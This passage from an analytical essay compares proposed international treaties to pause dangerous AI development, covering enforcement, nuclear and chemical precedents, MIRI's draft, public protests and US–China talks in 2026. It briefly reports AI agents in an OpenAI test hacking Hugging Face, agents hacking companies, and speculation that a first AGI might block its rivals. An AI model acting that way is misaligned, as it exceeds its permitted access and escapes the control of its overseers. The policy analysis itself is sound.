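Barten relies mainly on the last term. A government that thinks r is high will hold back without any threat of punishment. One that thinks r is almost zero will care only about qP, and neither treaty specifies P. Such a government would still want to inspect its rivals, because they might gain a military lead, so support for inspections would be poor evidence that a state meant to comply.

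The obvious penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes training too. The US did something similar in 2019, when it accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles and withdrew from it. But the conditional treaty stops only models whose risk is unacceptable, so a state that retaliated this way would have to continue training a model that its own testers considered too dangerous. Its rival might not believe that it would. The threat is more credible under PauseAI's broader ban, because that would also stop many models that are probably harmless.

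Barten's argument is more convincing for weaker countries. If the US, China and their close allies cooperated, they would control nearly the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and both leading powers would have reason to keep dangerous AI out of other hands. The history of the NPT shows that this may still not be enough. In the 1990s IAEA inspectors did their job and found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, citing "extraordinary events", and went on to build nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The US and China both opposed a North Korean bomb, but neither would risk a war or the collapse of the regime to prevent it.

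In a 2025 interview with the podcast London Futurists, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, Barten accepted that enforcement always depends on political will, but called nuclear non-proliferation more or less a success. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider it the most successful model available, since most countries have complied. That is a fair judgment for nuclear weapons, because the world has survived several failures. But MIRI argues that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and by that standard the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would be a disaster. North Korea could produce its own plutonium, however, while no country outside the present supply chain can make advanced AI chips. A coalition would therefore have a better chance of stopping a small state than it had with nuclear weapons, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

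The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more reason for hope. It has 193 members, and inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all the stockpiles that members declared, though this excludes any stockpiles they did not declare. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has been difficult against powerful or uncooperative states, and inspectors have had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than AI is likely to be, because they have little commercial value and armies had other ways to fight.

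The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their exports of arms and sensitive technology, is a much weaker precedent. Members decide by consensus, enforce the rules themselves and receive no inspectors, and China doesn't take part. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research that found the arrangement had no noticeable effect on arms sales, because the sales were too profitable. Still, the arrangement's shared lists of controlled goods have entered American and European law. A similar list could help states agree on which chips to track, but it wouldn't make them give up a lucrative technology.

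### Trade and shared benefits

Broader research on treaties is discouraging too. A 2022 study in *PNAS* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, found exceptions only among treaties on trade and finance. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, which discusses the study, adds that enforcement mechanisms were the main feature negotiators could change to make a treaty work better.

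This counts against both proposals as they stand, since neither contains penalties. It doesn't prove that adding penalties would solve the problem. States may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, and trade agreements bring regular profits that a halt on AI training would not.

Scholefield and colleagues cite the study and respond by looking for ways to make membership profitable. They consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. Under a plan they take from Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries that meet its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the US and China both took part, other states would risk losing access to the two largest AI industries. Benefit-sharing would give countries without leading AI companies a share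 of the technology, and might also appeal to leading countries that want new customers.

These incentives seem likely to attract smaller states. They do less to keep the US and China in, because both already have the technology and large markets that others want. The paper also leaves both incentives out of its list of treaty provisions, so negotiators would still have to decide who gets what. Sharing chips could make cheating easier. MIRI would instead give members access to supervised data centres, so they could use AI for beneficial purposes without owning the hardware.

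### What MIRI's draft adds

MIRI's proposal would penalize states that stay out by restricting trade with them. Members could trade AI chips with each other under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose companies could otherwise ignore the safety rules and undercut companies in member states. Non-members' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete.

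The earlier version of the draft sets deadlines for disputes between members. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council approves an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A state found in violation may have to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and the council can call for sanctions.

The draft permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort against both members and non-members. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to try sanctions and similar measures first, except in an emergency. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against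 measured Protective Actions.

A country that never signed has made no promise not to retaliate, and one with nuclear weapons could respond with a war that kills millions. Even a member might break its promise after a foreign air strike on its territory. The draft justifies striking first as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many lawyers would reject that argument when no armed attack has occurred or is about to occur. Protective Actions might therefore deter a small state but change little between the US and China, which are already unwilling to attack each other.

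MIRI also addresses withdrawal, the route that North Korea took. A member could withdraw only after 12 months' notice, and during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate, but its refusal would warn the others many months before its notice expired. Neither PauseAI nor the Observatory has proposed terms for withdrawal or said whether members could use force.

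## How have the proposals been received?

Much of the direct criticism of the conditional treaty has come from people who share Barten's fear of losing control of AI. In 2026 many more people joined protests and petitions against the race to build it. But people who want a pause or some kind of treaty don't necessarily accept the terms of either proposal.

### What readers made of the conditional treaty

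When Barten reposted his 2024 article on two online forums, one reader called the headline clickbait because it promised a solution to AI's existential risk, while the article left the crucial details to the AI safety institutes. Barten replied that Time had chosen the headline, and he changed it. He still believed a solution existed, but said he had only outlined it and that others would have to fill in many details, including when to pause.

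Another reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope that everyone could stop there. This objection is harder to answer, because a government would sign the conditional treaty while it has nothing to lose from a halt, but would have to keep its promise just after its companies had spent billions on the model. PauseAI adds that states are building AI into public services and defence, which makes it harder each year to act against the suppliers. Testing during development partly answers the objection, but it helps only if the tests give an early warning and the government acts on it.

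The hosts of the London Futurists podcast raised a similar problem with Barten in 2025, asking how a treaty could work when many parties are strongly tempted to cheat and cheating may be hard to detect. His view that enforcement always depends on political will is more an admission of the problem than a solution to it.

Barten had some hope that the incoming US president, Donald Trump, would supply that will. He wrote in Time that "perhaps a Trump government is exactly what is needed" to get China and other countries on board, and noted that Trump had expressed concern about AI. A reader objected that Trump's views owed more to the argument that the US should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like abilities, before China does. Barten didn't disagree, but he thought that people who learn how powerful AI could become often go on to worry about the risks. He admitted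 that this knowledge could also increase the danger. Both of them were partly right, since two years later Trump discusses superintelligence with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but opposes global rules on AI.

Other readers were friendlier. A contributor to *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence, offered help from the plan's team. Scholefield and colleagues later thanked Tolga Bilge, another contributor to the plan, for his insights.

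Barten made one of his better arguments in reply to a question under *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the 2025 paper. Even if one company solves the alignment problem and builds a safe AGI, many others may be able to build AGI too. If so, someone will sooner or later build an unsafe one, through malice or by accident. The safe system then protects people only if defending against a hostile AI is easier than attacking with one, and nobody knows whether it is. Barten saw a few ways to avoid this danger. The first AGI might improve so fast that it blocks all its rivals, or its owners might use it to sabotage them, though both would be illegal. States might also deter each other by threatening to disable any dangerous project. Or a treaty could keep unsafe projects from starting, which would make both alignment and strong defences unnecessary.

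This argument supports a treaty even if alignment turns out to be solvable, so it is also useful to PauseAI. It also sets a demanding standard for the treaty, because a single unsafe project outside it could cause disaster, and cheaper training makes such a project more likely.

### Is a full pause too much to ask?

Barten wrote in 2024 that many people did not find PauseAI's global pause "politically palatable". They thought AGI might still be a long way off and saw no reason to stop a technology that could do a lot of good in the meantime.

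PauseAI's leaders gave a general answer in 2026, though they didn't address it to Barten. They called the belief that a pause is impossible a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it keeps people from trying. They also said that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand, but that they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. Their disagreement with Barten, who sits on PauseAI's board, therefore seems to be partly about what kind of demand can rally a movement. The point about self-fulfilling beliefs is plausible, because politicians who privately favour a pause will keep quiet if each thinks the others oppose it. But this doesn't show that enough politicians favour one, particularly in Washington and Beijing.

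Opponents of a pause often argue that China would gain from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US must keep its lead. PauseAI replies that it asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", which is hard to reconcile with its call for individual countries to pause immediately.

The rest of PauseAI's reply cites evidence from China itself. A Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight in 2024, China's 2025 AI safety framework lists loss of control as a risk, and leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. PauseAI also acknowledges reports that the Chinese government is preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. This evidence suggests that China might negotiate, but not that it would agree to stop, because a government can worry about a technology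 and still race to build it, as the US does.

A pause might also backfire. Nora Belrose, whose figures on chip prices PauseAI quotes, has argued that it would push development into countries with weaker rules and deprive safety researchers of the advanced models they need to study. PauseAI grants that a badly designed pause could do harm, which is partly why it wants limits on chips and algorithms. Its answer on safety research is weaker. Barten pointed out in Time that alignment had progressed much more slowly than AI, so access to better models had not been enough, but that doesn't mean researchers would do better without them. The objection about safety research is less of a problem for the conditional treaty, because researchers could study each new generation of models until the institutes found one too dangerous.

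Both groups try to limit the loss of AI's benefits by exempting narrow AI. Barten gave climate models and the search for new medicines as examples. The exemption preserves fewer of these benefits if general models turn out to be better at such work than specialised ones.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the danger was too remote to regulate and compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Barten answered that progress can come in leaps, and that after another breakthrough like the Transformer, a few months of training might be enough to produce AGI, too little time for states to negotiate a treaty. His argument depends only on the chance of such a sudden arrival, not on its date. LeCun's comparison has become harder to defend since Anthropic warned in June 2026 about AI that builds its own successors.

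### How much support does PauseAI have?

PauseAI is small for an organisation with large aims. It says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and that it has groups in more than 15 countries but none yet in Asia. In mid-2026 it warned that its money would run out in October, and it needed $300,000 a year to survive.

PauseAI has still reached some politicians. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell was the main speaker and eight members of the parliament attended. One member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group's position. PauseAI has given two accounts of what else she said. In one, she said she could not act without public support, and in the other she only asked for more of it. Either way, the group took her response as proof that politicians need voters behind them before they will act on AI risk.

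The conference may have helped the conditional treaty more than PauseAI's own proposal. According to PauseAI, it led Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. His suggestion is close to Barten's idea, applied within Europe.

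PauseAI cites polls that put public support for a pause at 64% to 69%. But people can favour a pause without caring much about it, and a general question leaves out the drawbacks of a treaty, such as foreign inspections and slower improvements in products they use. Opinion may also differ between the countries that matter most. PauseAI cites an Edelman survey of November 2025 in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the US. It also cites a small study in which Chinese respondents were worried about specific dangers, but that is weak evidence of public pressure in China.

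Active support for PauseAI grew quickly in 2026. Only two people took part in its British chapter's first protest in 2023, the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In February 2026 the chapter helped draw about 300 people onto the streets of London. In September tens of thousands signed up within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. But PauseAI's largest rally so far, on 21 November, drew only around 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

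A week earlier, campaigners had organised marches to influence the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The French chapter, Pause IA, called one in Paris for 14 November (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, gives a route from the US embassy past the Chinese embassy to the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The turnout is unclear. An Arabic photo album from 24.ae, *مظاهرات مناهضة للذكاء الاصطناعي*, shows protests against AI in several European and American cities, but its caption doesn't name Paris.

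The San Francisco march on the same day drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026). Like PauseAI, one marcher, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, argued for a treaty because any company or country that slows down alone gives a rival the lead. The organisers, Stop The AI Race, wanted the two countries to ban superintelligence. A treaty between two states is closer to MIRI's latest draft than to PauseAI's original plan for a summit of all UN members.

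### Competing demands

The clearest rival to both treaties is a ban on superintelligence itself. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called for one in September 2026, writing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026). Barten had named Miotti two years earlier as someone thinking along similar lines, and they still share the same fear. But Miotti's demand for immediate action conflicts with a treaty that waits for a finding of danger.

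A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain than a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and it sounds less threatening to people who use today's models. But it would be difficult to enforce, because officials would have to decide before or during training whether a model will become superintelligent. They would probably need a compute threshold or tests to do so, and governments that accepted the ban would face many of the questions that PauseAI and the Observatory have tried to answer.

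Other campaigns have asked for a pause without relying on a treaty. WeMove Europe's August petition, *L’IA doit être à notre service, pas à celui des milliardaires* (2026), urged the EU to lead efforts to suspend dangerous AI development until companies had demonstrated safety to independent evaluators. Like PauseAI, it puts the burden of proof on developers. In October, American protesters demanded a freeze and wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

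Some of the new support has little to do with extinction. When Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December, many of their complaints were about the energy data centres use, as Mills reported. PauseAI has also used fear of unemployment to interest people in the larger risks. People with these concerns could help PauseAI draw large crowds, but they might be satisfied with limits on data centres or protection for jobs. The conditional treaty would do even less for them, because the Existential Risk Observatory left mass unemployment and environmental harm for possible later work.

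### What governments said in late 2026

AI was a main subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Early that week a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face during the summer. On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

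Both treaties are meant to keep AI under human control, but a declaration supporting that aim doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run or register a chip. "Pacing" could mean a pause or just slower growth. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke to the UN Security Council that week, and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Common standards would make it easier for institutes to accept each other's results under the conditional treaty, but wouldn't give the institutes the power to halt anything.

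Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to act through their own laws. He proposed that every country license AI systems and require a guarantee of safety before development as well as before release. Each country would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This would impose a condition similar to PauseAI's without waiting for a treaty, and it includes a penalty, which PauseAI's treaty lacks. It would work best in large markets that companies depend on.

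PauseAI thinks a treaty needs a government with enough standing to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In mid-2026, PauseAI was still trying to build the public support that might persuade a government to convene them.

Trump has been more open to agreements with China alone. Days after his UN speech, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the two governments use that term for AI in general, a ban on superintelligence in particular becomes harder to negotiate, even though the change might seem to help ControlAI.

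Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without defining it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave one concrete result, an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A laboratory could follow such a rule and still train a model of any size, because the rule concerns how armies use AI.

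The two leaders remain far apart on anything broader. At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In public, the US is now the more reluctant of the two, which complicates the usual objection that China would never cooperate. But Xi has not offered to stop training or let in inspectors, and China, which is behind in chips, has an obvious interest in slowing the US.

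Chips were also the subject on which the talks made the least progress. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the meeting. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day the two leaders met. Either treaty would require these governments to give each other a reliable account of their chips, but each now has good reason to hide what it has.
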